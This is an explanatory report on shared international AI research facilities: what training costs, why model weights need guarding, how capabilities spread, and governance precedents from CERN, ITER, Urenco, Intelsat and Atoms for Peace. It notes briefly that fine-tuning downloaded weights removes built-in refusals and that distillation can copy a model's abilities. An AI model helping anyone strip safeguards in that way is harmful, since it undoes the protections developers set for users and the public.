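# Shared international AI research facilities: their design, their security rules and the licensing of the models they release

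## What a shared AI research facility is and what it is meant to prevent

A shared AI research facility is an institution, on one site or several, where researchers from several states work on artificial intelligence under common rules. The member states pool money, computers and people, and agree in advance on what those people may take home. Most public discussion of the idea uses the name "CERN for AI", after the European particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, but writers apply the name to quite different institutions. RAND, an American research institute, sorted these visions into five concepts in *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025).

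Nobody has yet built a shared research facility for frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability reached so far. The closest thing to one is the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), which France, Germany, Italy, Poland, Finland, Luxembourg and the Netherlands launched on 2 December 2026. Libnanews, in *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI*, describes it as a non-profit laboratory that will run on public computing time and contributions from industry. It should start work in 2027, according to the Polish newspaper Super Express, in *Powstanie europejskie laboratorium AI. Polska dołącza do technologicznej szarży*. Its founders want both open science and spin-off companies, and they have not yet settled the licences for its results or its models. Leaving the licences until later may be fine for a laboratory that plans to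 work on simulation and models of the physical world, but a facility meant to keep dangerous capability from spreading would be designed largely around them.

### What training takes

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, name data, algorithms and computing power as the three technical inputs to an AI model. People with the right skills have to combine them.

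Developers start by collecting, filtering and cleaning data, much of it from the internet. In the first stage of training, called pre-training, they feed this data to a neural network, a large web of simple processing units. Whenever the network makes a mistake, an algorithm slightly adjusts the strength of the connections between the units. Pre-training takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the field by more than 100 independent experts. In the next stage, post-training, staff refine the model with chosen examples and with rewards for good answers, which takes fewer chips and more human labour. The final connection strengths are called the model's weights, and a finished model is roughly a very long list of them.

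The same survey puts the cost of building a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. That figure is consistent with the cost of the final training run but leaves out most of the spending before it. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, only about a tenth of it on the final runs of models it released. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and other research. Final runs also took a minority of spending at two much smaller Chinese developers, about 23% of MiniMax's $141 million and 12% of Z.ai's $216 million. Research staff are also a large expense, at 29–49% of the development cost of models of GPT-4's generation, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI. It put hardware at 47–67% and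 energy at a few per cent.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. A typical one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion up front. In an Epoch AI model that spreads this purchase over the life of the equipment, the full yearly cost is about $8.5 billion, or $8.5 million per megawatt.

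The European laboratory looks small beside these numbers. Its seven founders are considering a contribution of 100 million processor-hours a year, equivalent to about 11,400 chips running day and night. Used in a single three-month run, the same hours would occupy about 46,000 chips. That is within the range for pre-training a large model, if the states can gather enough chips in one place, but it would leave nothing for the experiments that take up most of a developer's budget. The first argument for pooling is therefore scale, since even seven fairly rich states together would contribute enough for perhaps one serious attempt a year.

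### Why the weights are the thing to guard

All this spending produces a file of model weights. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte and fits on a pocket-sized disk. Anyone with a copy can skip the data collection, the failed experiments and the training run. They still need chips to run the model, and a great many to serve millions of users, but answering one person's questions takes a tiny fraction of the chips used for training.

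Nobody can recall published weights, which have "no undo button", as *Beyond the Binary* (2026) puts it. A hosting platform can take a model down, which deters casual users, but anyone who has already saved the file keeps it and can post it elsewhere. A developer that keeps its model on its own servers can fix a flaw for every user at once, but people who have downloaded a copy may never install the new version. They can also train their copy further on examples of their own choosing, which is a fairly cheap way to remove the refusals that the developer built in.

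Theft produces the same situation without the developer's consent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public case of stolen weights up to December 2025, but it also found reason to think that AI data centres could not withstand the most capable attackers. The lack of confirmed cases is only mildly reassuring, because copying a file leaves the original in place and the owner may not notice.

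An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, even if the licence restricts their use. An open-source model must also come with the freedom to use, study, modify and share it for any purpose. Meta's Llama models are not open source, because they come with restrictive licences and without their training code.

### How a capability spreads

Proliferation is the spread of a dangerous capability to states, groups or persons who did not have it. Dangerous AI capabilities are hard to single out because most of the important ones are dual-use, meaning useful for both civilian and military or otherwise harmful purposes. In one competition, an AI agent (a model that acts on its own through software tools) found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. The same list of vulnerabilities could help an engineer fix the software or an attacker exploit it.

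An AI capability can spread through a model's weights, methods and code, skilled people, or access to computing power. The weights are the simplest channel because a single transfer moves the whole capability.

Methods and code give away less at once than model weights do, but they may be worth more than they seem. If nine-tenths of a developer's computing budget goes on finding out what works, a short and accurate account of what works saves the next developer a great deal of money. Denain and Wu list the ways this knowledge spreads: publications, rumours, study of a rival's model from the outside, and even the knowledge that something is possible. One route is distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher" and so needs neither the teacher's weights nor its code. Some researchers have done this with as few as 1,000 examples, while Anthropic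 has disclosed that MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude. Distillation does not by itself advance the frontier, but it can bring a follower much closer to it. Protecting the weights is therefore not enough for a shared facility if members can ask the model unlimited questions and keep the answers.

It is harder to say how much a follower saves. If followers can skip the exploration, they should put a larger share of their computing into final training runs than OpenAI does. MiniMax does, but Z.ai's share is only slightly larger, and Denain and Wu rightly avoid concluding much from three companies.

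Knowledge that leaves with skilled people is the hardest kind of leak for a facility to prevent, because guards can search their bags but can't make them forget what they know. Sastry and colleagues give the example of the Transformer, the network design behind most of today's leading models. Its inventors worked with roughly the data and computing power that the field already had, so the advance came from the people. Researchers also learn things they never write down, such as which promising ideas failed and how an expensive training run goes wrong.

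Computing power is easier to control than data, algorithms and trained models, which are easy to share and hard to take back. Chips are physical objects, and Sastry and colleagues argue that states can control them for four reasons: large clusters are easy to detect, an owner can exclude others from a machine, anyone can count chips and measure their speed, and a handful of firms dominate key steps in making them.

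Even so, some chips appear to get past the export controls. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, a gap that Epoch AI's *Data Insights* finds consistent with large-scale chip smuggling. Trade statistics can disagree for other reasons, so the gap strongly suggests smuggling but doesn't prove it. China also still appears to be short of chips. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. But chip controls would have limits even if nobody evaded them. Some narrow models can be dangerous without much computing power, and people can use chips they don't own through an account on someone else's cluster, which is what a shared facility gives its users.

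### Access in return for restraint

Members of the facility can use machines and models that few of them could afford alone, and they vote on how the institution runs. In return, they accept limits on what they take away. For instance, a member's researchers might study a model's behaviour on the premises and publish their findings after a review, while the model's weights stay at the facility.

CERN is the usual model for voting in a shared facility, with one vote for each member state, whatever its size. The policy institute Chatham House sees this as some protection against capture by any single state or by companies. It also reports hopes that have little to do with proliferation, such as public tools for auditing AI systems and less dependence on private laboratories. These hopes affect which states will sign. A state with no frontier developer of its own joins for access. At the EFAI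 launch in Paris, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, complained that the United States and China had been restricting access to advanced technologies, as Hürriyet Daily News reported in *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (2026). Those two countries have most of the leading laboratories, so they need access much less. The main thing they could hope to gain from a shared facility is some assurance about what everybody else is doing.

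Offering members access in exchange for restraint creates two difficulties. Serious study of a model can require the ability to copy it, and Chatham House reports a concern that such access would let models spread before anyone had tested them properly. Members also get access at once but must exercise restraint for years, even after they leave the facility and take their people home.

The harder problem is probably controlling what developers outside the facility release. By October 2026 the best open-weight model, from Z.ai, was only six to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capabilities, on the measure used in Epoch AI's series. If outside developers keep publishing at that pace, a shared facility that built a frontier model and guarded it perfectly would keep similar capabilities from becoming public for about half a year. That delay could be well worth having if defenders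 use it to repair the software flaws that the new model can find. To achieve more than that, the facility would need either a much longer lead or some control over the developers who had not joined.

### Three things called a sandbox

Many designs would use a "sandbox" to make members keep to their agreement. The term causes confusion because lawyers and engineers already use it to mean other things.

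A research sandbox, the sense used here, is a closed computing environment where approved people can work with models or data but cannot freely take them out. Every file or result must pass a review, called the output check, before it leaves.

A regulatory sandbox is a legal arrangement in which a regulator lets a firm try out a new product for a limited time, under supervision and often with some of the usual rules relaxed. Spain has used one to work out what the European Union's AI Act requires of high-risk systems in practice. The OECD's *Why AI Sandboxes matter for responsible innovation and public trust* reports a count of more than 60 sandboxes for AI, data and technology around the world by February 2025. The count includes what the OECD calls "operational" sandboxes, which host data and give users access to it under controlled conditions. These are similar to a research sandbox, while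 a regulatory sandbox is nearly the opposite of one because it loosens the rules for the people inside.

In software engineering, a sandbox is a container that limits what a program can touch. An operator might use one to stop an AI agent from posting to the internet or editing the computer's files. This kind of sandbox guards against the program, while a research sandbox also guards against its human users. The operators of a shared facility that ran AI agents would presumably want both.

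### From membership to a stranger's computer

Releasing a model from such a facility would involve a long series of decisions. States would first have to agree on who belongs, who decides, and what research rivals are willing to do together. A researcher from a member state would have to pass a background check before entering the sandbox. Export law would still apply inside. If the site were in the United States, showing a foreign researcher controlled technology could count as an export to her country, even if nothing crossed a border. If she wanted to take a result out, someone would have to judge whether it was safe to release. In some cases, the members might decide to publish the weights of a whole model. They could attach a licence with use restrictions, which are clauses that forbid named uses such as unlawful surveillance. Strangers whom no member state has vetted could then download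 the weights, perhaps without reading the licence.

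## How earlier international projects shared results and guarded technology

States have pooled research, and they have let foreigners use a technology without teaching them to make it, but they have seldom tried to do both in one institution. CERN and ITER, a fusion reactor under construction in southern France, exist mainly to share what they learn. Urenco enriches uranium, Intelsat ran communications satellites, and Atoms for Peace was an American programme of nuclear exports. In these last three, the states that held the technology wanted others to use it but still hoped to control it.

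### CERN has to publish

Under Article II of CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), the laboratory does research "of a pure scientific and fundamental character", has no concern with work for military requirements, and must publish its results or otherwise make them generally available. The same sentence appears in the original version, which the UK Foreign Office (1960) printed, so the 1971 amendments did not change it.

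CERN's ban on military work does not apply to its member states. Britain, for example, had tested an atomic bomb the year before the founders signed the convention. Under Article III, member states must help people and scientific information move between laboratories, but they may withhold anything they think would harm their security if shared. CERN itself has no similar right to withhold results from the public.

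Members pay according to their income. Every three years the Council, on which they all sit, sets a scale based on each state's average net national income over the latest three years for which statistics exist. The Council can cap any one state's share and reduce a poorer member's contribution. Each state has one vote, however much it pays. Most decisions need a simple majority of those voting, the budget needs two-thirds of those voting, a new programme needs two-thirds of all members, and admitting a new member needs a unanimous vote. A state whose arrears exceed its last two years' contributions normally loses its vote.

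A state that joins late also has to pay towards the machines the others have already built. An AI facility might well want this rule, since its early members would carry the risk of the first training runs. The price would be hard to set, though, because a model loses much of its value within a year or two.

CERN can accept its duty to publish, set out in Article II of its Convention, because its papers give readers no dangerous power. The announcement of the Higgs boson in 2012 did not enable anyone to do harm, and repeating the work required a 27-kilometre ring of magnets. CERN also has no commercial competitor, so its members lose no sales by publishing. A treaty that copied Article II would arguably oblige an AI facility to publish its model weights, which are far easier to put to use. Its drafters could define "results" to mean papers but not models, but they would then have to write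 the secrecy rules themselves, since CERN's Convention has none for its own findings.

### ITER's members pay in parts

ITER is meant to show that fusing hydrogen nuclei can be a practical source of energy. Its seven members are China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia, the United States and Euratom, the European Union's nuclear body. They signed the founding agreement in Paris on 21 November 2006. Its text accompanies the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 17 November 2006 on Provisional Application of the Agreement* (2006). Europe bears 45.6% of the construction cost and Russia 9.1%, according to Mitk.am's *Ինչու է Մոսկվան դեռևս դեր ունի Եվրոպայի ITER միաձուլման նախագծում* (2026), an Armenian version of a Euronews report. The other five members each bear about the same share as Russia.

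Most of this contribution comes as finished parts. Each member sets up a "domestic agency", which orders components from manufacturers, usually domestic ones, and has them shipped to the site in France. The ITER Organization then assembles them. Governments like the arrangement because the money stays in the country and their own firms learn to build fusion machinery.

This arrangement gives the site's managers limited control. The director-general must make sure that the parts are good enough, but he doesn't buy them from the factories. If a supplier falls behind, he cannot move the order to another country unless the members concerned agree. The Council must agree unanimously to change the overall cost shares, set the total budget, choose the director-general or admit new members. On lesser matters, the members seek consensus and, if they fail to reach it, hold a vote weighted to reflect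 their contributions.

When the partners signed the ITER agreement, they expected to spend roughly €5 billion on construction and produce the first plasma in 2016. In July 2024 the director-general, Pietro Barabaschi, presented a schedule in which research starts in 2034 and the machine first runs in 2039 on deuterium and tritium, the fuel it needs for substantial fusion power. He put the added cost at about €5 billion, as much as the original estimate. The total cost is hard to state exactly because each member pays its own manufacturers at its own prices.

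Some of the delay comes from building something for the first time, and no one can say precisely how much the in-kind system added. It clearly made some problems worse, because all the parts have to fit one machine and a defect in one member's work holds up everyone. South Korea and Europe each make some of the nine steel sectors of the vacuum vessel, the chamber that holds the plasma. In November 2022 ITER announced that the edges of the first sectors were too far out of shape to weld as planned, and its engineers later lifted one sector back out of the assembly pit for repair.

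An AI facility could tolerate much less delay than ITER. The ITER Agreement runs for 35 years, and fusion researchers will still want the machine if it starts four years late. A facility that opened four years late to study frontier models would have chips and methods several generations old. It would also have less reason to accept contributions of components instead of money, because chips are standard products that it could buy if it got permission, whereas ITER's magnets had to be custom-made.

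### What each ITER member keeps and what it shares

The ITER members divide intellectual property into two classes. "Background" property is whatever a party had before the ITER Agreement or developed outside it. "Generated" property is what a member, its contractors or the ITER Organization creates while carrying out the Agreement.

Suppose a company invents a better joint for superconducting cable while filling an ITER order. Under the ITER Agreement, the joint is generated property, which the company can own and patent. But the other members must get a free and irrevocable licence to use it in publicly funded fusion research. They must also be able to obtain a licence for commercial fusion, on terms no worse than the company's country gives to third parties. For uses outside fusion, the Agreement only encourages the owner to make a deal.

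The secret cable-making method is background property, and the company keeps it. If the method were patented instead of secret, the other members could use it free of charge in public fusion research wherever ITER needed it. Because it is secret, only the ITER Organization gets a free licence, and only for purposes such as building, running and repairing the reactor. The Organization must keep the method confidential and pay compensation if it misuses it. When another member wants the method for its own public research, the owner must try to offer either a commercial licence or the finished cable. The owner can therefore meet this obligation by selling cable without revealing the method. ITER's *Intellectual property* describes these duties as varying in strictness from case to case.

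The ITER Organization owns what its staff invent and licenses it free of charge to all members for fusion research. Scientific results must be made public after a reasonable delay for patenting. The Council must agree unanimously on the rules before anyone licenses intellectual property generated by the project to a company from a non-member state.

A shared AI facility could copy much of this for code, data sets and chip designs, but trained models are harder to handle. If one member brings a trained model and the facility trains it further on another member's data, the resulting weights mix background and generated intellectual property, and engineers cannot separate the two. The ITER members foresaw inventions whose features cannot be separated, and left the joint creators to agree on co-ownership among themselves. That is sensible when such cases are exceptions, but they would be normal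 with AI models.

A country that withdraws from ITER also keeps its licence to use the joint technology in fusion research, which harms nobody. If an AI facility had given its members copies of a dangerous model's weights, the same clause would let a departing state keep them.

### A promise of peaceful use

Under Article 20 of the ITER Agreement, the members may use what they receive or generate through the project only for peaceful purposes, and they may not transfer it to anyone for nuclear weapons or other non-peaceful purposes. These restrictions do not cover technology that a member acquires or develops independently. The article also leaves national export controls intact, so no member has to hand over anything its own law forbids it to export.

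In Article 20 of the ITER agreement, the members promise to take "appropriate measures", consult one another and have the Council set a non-proliferation policy. The article does not create inspectors. ITER can probably manage without its own because the partners see relatively little military danger in a fusion experiment, and other treaties already cover nuclear materials. A powerful general-purpose AI model has many more military uses, and an outsider observing how a data centre runs would find it hard to tell whether a member had used the model for one of them.

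### Removing a partner

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 put both projects under strain. CERN was able to cut most of its ties with Russia because the country had never been a member, and had only observer status and a cooperation agreement that ran for five years at a time.

The CERN Council suspended Russia's observer status on 8 March 2022, two weeks after the invasion of Ukraine (Physics Today, 2024). Its early measures also halted exchanges of money, materials and staff (World Nuclear News, *CERN's decision to end cooperation with Russian scientists criticised by Moscow*). A year later, the experimental teams stopped listing Russian institutes on their papers. The cooperation agreement would renew automatically unless one side gave at least six months' notice before it expired. In December 2023 the Council decided to let it lapse, and CERN (2023) announced that all relations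 with Russian institutions would cease on 30 November 2024. About 500 scientists stood to be affected (Dawn, *500 scientists to be impacted if Europe lab cuts Russia ties*, 2024). CERN continued to work with Russians employed by institutes elsewhere.

The one link that survived was CERN's separate agreement with the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research, an intergovernmental laboratory near Moscow. Meduza (2024), citing the science outlet T-invariant, reports that 13 of CERN's 23 member states voted in June 2024 to end the agreement, three short of the 16 needed for a two-thirds majority.

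ITER has kept Russia as a full member, according to Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia — But not in nuclear fusion* (September 2026). The ITER Agreement lets any party except Euratom withdraw after ten years, but it has no clause for expelling one. Adding such a clause would take a unanimous Council vote and ratification by every party, so Russia could block it. The project also needs Russian parts, including, according to Mitk.am, one of the large ring-shaped magnet coils, the upper ports of the vacuum vessel, and gyrotrons, which heat the plasma with powerful electromagnetic waves.

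Olena Lapenko of the Ukrainian think tank DiXi Group finds Russia's continued participation in ITER indefensible. In an article summarised in European Pravda's *Почему РФ сохраняет сотрудничество с европейцами в ядерной сфере* (2026), she argues that ITER gives Russia access to technology with possible military uses, and that its legal immunities weaken the enforcement of sanctions. She takes CERN's break with Russia as proof that the real obstacle is a lack of political will. She is right that the other partners could reduce cooperation if they wanted to. But the law matters more than she allows, since CERN only had to let an agreement expire, while ITER's partners would have to end a treaty or amend it with Russia's consent.

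These precedents suggest that an AI facility should have expiry dates, an expulsion clause that the accused member cannot veto, and no part that only one member can supply. Even then, expelling a member would not recover what its researchers had already learned. This hardly matters at CERN, because CERN publishes its results.

### How Khan got the centrifuge designs

Urenco was founded to make fuel for power stations, but its technology, the gas centrifuge, can also make material for bombs. A gas centrifuge is a tube that spins uranium gas so fast that the lighter isotope, uranium-235, separates from the heavier uranium-238. Natural uranium is less than 1% uranium-235. Power reactors need 3 or 4%, and bomb makers prefer about 90%, a level at which 15 to 20 kilograms of uranium is enough for a crude weapon. These figures come from Albright's *Peddling Peril*, which also describes the theft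 in detail.

Governments recognized early that the spread of gas centrifuge technology was dangerous. Burr, in *The United States and Gas Centrifuge Technology*, dates an understanding on secrecy among the United States, Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands to 1960. The three European states agreed to develop the centrifuge together in the 1970 Treaty of Almelo and founded Urenco the following year. Citizens of any other country needed approval from a Joint Committee of the three governments before seeing Urenco's classified designs.

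In May 1972, Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist with a doctorate from Leuven, took a job at FDO, an Amsterdam engineering firm that worked for Urenco's Dutch partner. FDO told the security officers that his work would involve only low-level information, so it did not have to submit an application and Khan never went before the committee. His supporters at the firm added that he wanted to settle in the Netherlands, but nobody checked whether he had applied for citizenship. Albright reports that Khan's clearance covered only low-level Dutch material and excluded the British and German designs.

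His colleagues liked him and soon ignored the limits on his access. In 1974 FDO had him help translate a backlog of German documents because he knew German and Dutch. He worked in a temporary building beside the Almelo plant, known as the "brain box", where staff treated him as fully cleared. FDO also let him take documents home, where his wife translated some of them, though she had no clearance. He obtained detailed drawings of two Dutch centrifuges and one German one, and information about more advanced machines.

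India tested a nuclear device in May 1974. In September Khan wrote to Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, offering his help, and by 1975 he was reportedly passing designs and lists of suppliers to a Pakistani official in Brussels. Orders for unusual components exposed him. One, sent by the Pakistani embassy to a French company, was plainly based on a particular Dutch centrifuge report. The Dutch economics minister, Ruud Lubbers, decided against an immediate arrest. He later said he had not been thinking about proliferation and had worried more about American and Japanese competitors. FDO moved Khan to less sensitive work, and in December 1975 he left for Pakistan.

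A British government file on the affair, summarised in Nonproarchive's *Part 1* (2021), shows some confusion over what clearance Khan had. It also suggests that officials wrongly assumed anyone with a security clearance could safely see centrifuge designs, although the vetting was meant to protect state secrets, not to stop the spread of weapons technology. No one reviewed Khan's position after the Indian test gave him a new reason to help Pakistan. A shared AI facility would face both problems, because its researchers would come from states whose relations could change at any time.

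Pakistan needed more than the drawings to build a bomb programme, because its industry could not make the precision parts. Khan wrote that the project would have failed early without his contacts among European manufacturers. Nonproarchive mentions an order for 6,200 steel tubes. Pakistan took years to turn the designs into working centrifuges, and the technology then spread to Iran, Libya and apparently North Korea, as the Los Angeles Times' *Dutch Confirm Possible Spread of Arms Secrets* reported. A Dutch court convicted Khan, but the conviction was later overturned.

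Export officials had years in which they might have noticed Pakistan's purchases. They would not have that time if someone stole model weights, because the thief would not need a factory or a list of specialist suppliers.

### Machines that the operator may not look into

Urenco's governments later separated the running of centrifuges from the knowledge of how to make them. In 2005 Britain, Germany and the Netherlands signed the Treaty of Cardiff with France, whose nuclear company Areva wanted to replace an old enrichment plant. Urenco and Areva became equal owners of the Enrichment Technology Company (ETC), which develops and makes the centrifuges. ETC holds the designs and supplies machines to both owners, which compete with each other to sell enrichment.

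Hibbs and Rengifo (2013), in *Would Urenco's Sale Pose a Proliferation Risk?*, describe the resulting plants as black boxes, because the operator runs the centrifuges without access to the technology inside them. ETC has made a few exceptions, sharing limited design information with people who assemble the machines on site and with regulators who need to know that a plant is safe. When Urenco opened a plant in New Mexico in 2010, ETC shared this information with a small number of people at Urenco's American subsidiary and at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

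The *Agreement regarding Collaboration in Centrifuge Technology* (UK Foreign Office, 2005) puts ETC under a committee of the four governments. Each government has one vote, and all decisions must be unanimous, including decisions to send centrifuge technology outside their territories. The committee can give ETC binding orders. Owning shares gives no right to see classified information. If a country loses such information, or reasonably suspects that an unauthorised person has seen it, its security agency must promptly tell the committee and the other three agencies, investigate, and report what it has done to prevent a repeat.

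Hibbs and Rengifo call these protections relatively robust. They base this mostly on the design of the rules, which seems fair because a successful theft might stay hidden for years, as Khan's did. This is probably the most useful precedent for an AI facility, because it shows that rival companies and states with different interests will accept a machine they are not allowed to open if they can rely on its supply.

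The obvious AI equivalent of sharing enriched uranium but not centrifuge technology is to let members send questions to a model while the weights stay on the facility's servers. But enriched uranium reveals little about how to build a centrifuge, while members could use a model's answers to train a similar model, a technique called distillation. The facility would therefore also need to limit questions and replies. Safety researchers would also constantly ask for access to the model's internals, because their work often consists of examining its internal calculations. Cases where it is unclear how much access to allow could end up outnumbering the clear ones.

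Urenco's history also shows that a gap in a peaceful-use clause can go unnoticed for a long time. On 29 June 2026 Urenco announced that the British government had asked it to help make reactor fuel for defence purposes. Britain's nuclear submarines run on weapon-grade uranium. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *United Kingdom asks Urenco to support its military enrichment program* (2026) finds that the treaties mostly do not prevent this. The Treaty of Almelo bars the joint company from making weapon-grade uranium for nuclear weapons, but submarine fuel is not a weapon. The treaty's ban on developing centrifuges outside the partnership covers only commercial use, so Britain could build a separate military plant.

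The partners could still use their votes in ETC's corporate structure to refuse to supply centrifuges. The Dutch government has indicated that it won't. It told its parliament that Britain had reserved the right, when Urenco was founded, to use the technology for national defence, and that Urenco has to cooperate. Germany had made no public statement when the Panel wrote. If the members of an AI facility want "peaceful use" to exclude all military work, they will have to say so, and members whose armed forces already use AI may not agree.

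### Intelsat sold the service and kept the know-how in few hands

Intelsat let its members use satellites that most of them could not have built. The US Congress created the Communications Satellite Corporation in 1962 to set up a worldwide system with foreign partners. The resulting organisation, Intelsat, began with eleven countries (COMSAT, 1978). The treaty that made it permanent, INTELSAT (1971), starts from the principle that all nations should have satellite communications "on a global and nondiscriminatory basis".

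Each member's telecommunications body invested in proportion to how much it used the satellites. On the board that ran the business, votes were roughly proportional to investment, with a cap to stop any one country from dominating. In a separate assembly, each state had one vote. A small country could have its telephone calls carried across an ocean for a modest investment. It did not need to know how to build satellites, and it learned nothing about building them by taking part.

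The satellites came mostly from American manufacturers such as Hughes, which were well ahead of the Europeans. At the negotiations for the permanent treaty, Britain's delegate complained that a prudent business would avoid "being entirely in the hands of one source" and doubted that anyone knew the true cost of spreading the work more widely (*Statements of Committee IV of the Plenipotentiary Conference on Definitive Arrangements*, 1969).

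The United States also tried to discourage competing systems. It would launch the Franco-German Symphonie satellites in the 1970s only if their owners accepted limits on commercial use. This helped persuade European governments to build their own rocket, Ariane. Similarly, states that receive only an AI service may gladly pay for it and still start their own programme, especially if they suspect that the supplier will cut them off.

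Intelsat's arrangement was easier than an AI facility's in one important way, because telephone circuits are almost harmless. Intelsat could sell its members as many as they wanted and had to protect only the knowledge of how to build satellites. A frontier model can be dangerous even if members can only use it as a service, since a member could have it find flaws in another country's software without having the weights.

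### A reactor on the strength of a promise

President Eisenhower proposed Atoms for Peace to the United Nations in December 1953. The United States would help other countries use nuclear energy in return for a promise to use it peacefully. India became the best-known case. In 1955 Canada agreed to give India a research reactor based on a Canadian one, and the United States agreed to provide the heavy water it needed to run. The reactor, called CIRUS, started up in July 1960, according to the Nuclear Museum. It cost about $17 million, of which Canada paid $9.5 million as foreign aid, according to DiaNuke's *Exporting Disaster*, a critical history of Canadian reactor sales from an anti-nuclear campaign group.

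A reactor of this kind turns some of its uranium fuel into plutonium. India built a reprocessing plant on the same site, extracted the plutonium from the spent fuel, and used it in its May 1974 nuclear test. The National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011) describes the safeguards on the reactor as lax.

India had promised to use the American heavy water only for research into, and use of, atomic energy for peaceful purposes. It then called its test a peaceful nuclear explosion. The Americans had anticipated this claim and told India in writing in 1970 that they would not accept any nuclear explosive as peaceful, whatever its purpose, according to a State Department cable to the American ambassador in Delhi (Schneider, *Indian Nuclear Explosion*). The cable also cites a 1972 opinion from Canada's nuclear regulator that India could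 easily divert enough material for a first device and pass it off as scrap or processing losses. But by then India had had the reactor for a decade, and the suppliers had very little left to withhold.

CIRUS resembles a released open-weight model more than a guarded facility, because India had the reactor itself and its suppliers relied on a promise about how it would be used. Canada and the United States were still in a better position than a model's publisher. They knew where the reactor was, an American satellite photographed the site in 1966, and they could have made inspections a condition of supply. India also needed 14 years and a second plant to get from a working reactor to a nuclear explosion. Retraining a downloaded model is far quicker, and the publisher does not know where it happens.

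### The five precedents side by side

The table lists CIRUS as the example of Atoms for Peace, since the programme worked through agreements with individual countries and its terms varied.

| Project | Who pays | Who votes | Who receives the results | What is withheld | What went wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CERN | Members, according to national income | One vote per member | Everyone, through publication | None of CERN's own results; members may keep their security secrets | A majority wanted to end the link with the institute near Moscow but fell short of two-thirds |
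| ITER | Seven members, mostly in parts; Europe about 45%, the others about 9% each | Unanimity on major questions; otherwise consensus or votes weighted by contribution | Members, through licences; the public, through scientific papers | Suppliers' confidential methods from before or outside the project | Full fusion operation slipped to 2039; costs rose by billions; the partners cannot expel Russia |
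| Urenco and ETC | British and Dutch governments, German utilities and, for half of ETC, the French company Orano | Three governments by consensus over Urenco; four unanimously over ETC | Power companies get enriched uranium; plant operators get working centrifuges | How to design and make a centrifuge | Khan took the designs before the black-box system existed; Britain now wants help with military fuel |
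| Intelsat | Members, according to use | Mainly by investment on the board; one vote per state in the assembly | All members, as communications capacity | Satellite know-how, held mostly by American firms | Members depended on one country's industry, and Europe built its own launcher |
| Atoms for Peace (CIRUS) | Canada paid over half; the United States provided heavy water | No joint body; each supplier made its own agreement with India | India, which ran the reactor | Very little once the reactor was running | India used the plutonium in its 1974 nuclear test |

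## The proposed designs and who would govern them

CERN's founders agreed how members would vote, what each would pay, and what would happen to a member that fell behind on its payments. Proposals for shared AI facilities mostly describe what the facility should do, and few specify a voting rule.

### What each facility would produce

Sorting the proposals by what the facility would produce is simpler than using RAND's five concepts of a "CERN for AI".

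Some of the proposed facilities would train frontier models. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a single institution that would train them for the whole world. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a group of middle-sized economies build a competitor to the American and Chinese developers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes that the United States, its allies and the leading companies train models together.

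Other facilities would do little or no frontier training. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes a "Frontier AI Collaborative", which would acquire or commission models for countries that lack them, and an "AI Safety Project", which would study how to make other people's models safe. *Enhancing International Cooperation in AI Research* (2022), from Stanford University's AI policy institute, HAI, had earlier proposed a more academic body, a laboratory on the campus of an existing university.

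RAND suggests judging such bodies with Porter's five forces, a business strategy tool that covers existing rivals, possible newcomers, substitutes, suppliers and customers. This is useful here because outsiders would have power over the facility. A facility that trains models depends on AI chipmakers, and its members can use an open-weight model instead of the facility's. A safety institute depends on the companies whose models it studies.

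### One developer and a ban on the rest

MAGIC would be the only institution in the world allowed to train advanced AI. Hausenloy and colleagues designed it to prevent threats to humanity's survival. Its member states would forbid anyone else to train a model with more than a set amount of computing, with a suggested limit of 10²⁴ floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications). Cloud companies already track the size of their customers' jobs, so each state could order them to refuse any job above the limit. The states would also check on one another. Countries that stayed out or broke the rules would lose access to AI chips and the equipment for making them.

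The limit was strict even in 2023. GPT-4, which was already on sale, had taken about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train by Belfield's figures, twenty times the limit. The limit would also have to keep falling, as Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge, because developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the cost of reaching a given performance falls about tenfold every two years. Some of that comes from cheaper chips, but if most of it comes from better methods, the limit for late 2026 should be less than a tenth of the one for 2023. A run of 10²³ operations, a tenth of the 2023 limit, takes about a month on a hundred of Nvidia's H100 chips, and renting them for that month costs about $200,000. A ban aimed at a handful of large companies would therefore soon have to cover many small ones as well.

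Inside the facility, researchers would begin with models about as capable as the largest of the day and try to build equally capable ones that people can understand and keep within limits. They would move on to stronger models only after showing that the existing ones were safe. If they could not show this, they would stop and wait for a breakthrough.

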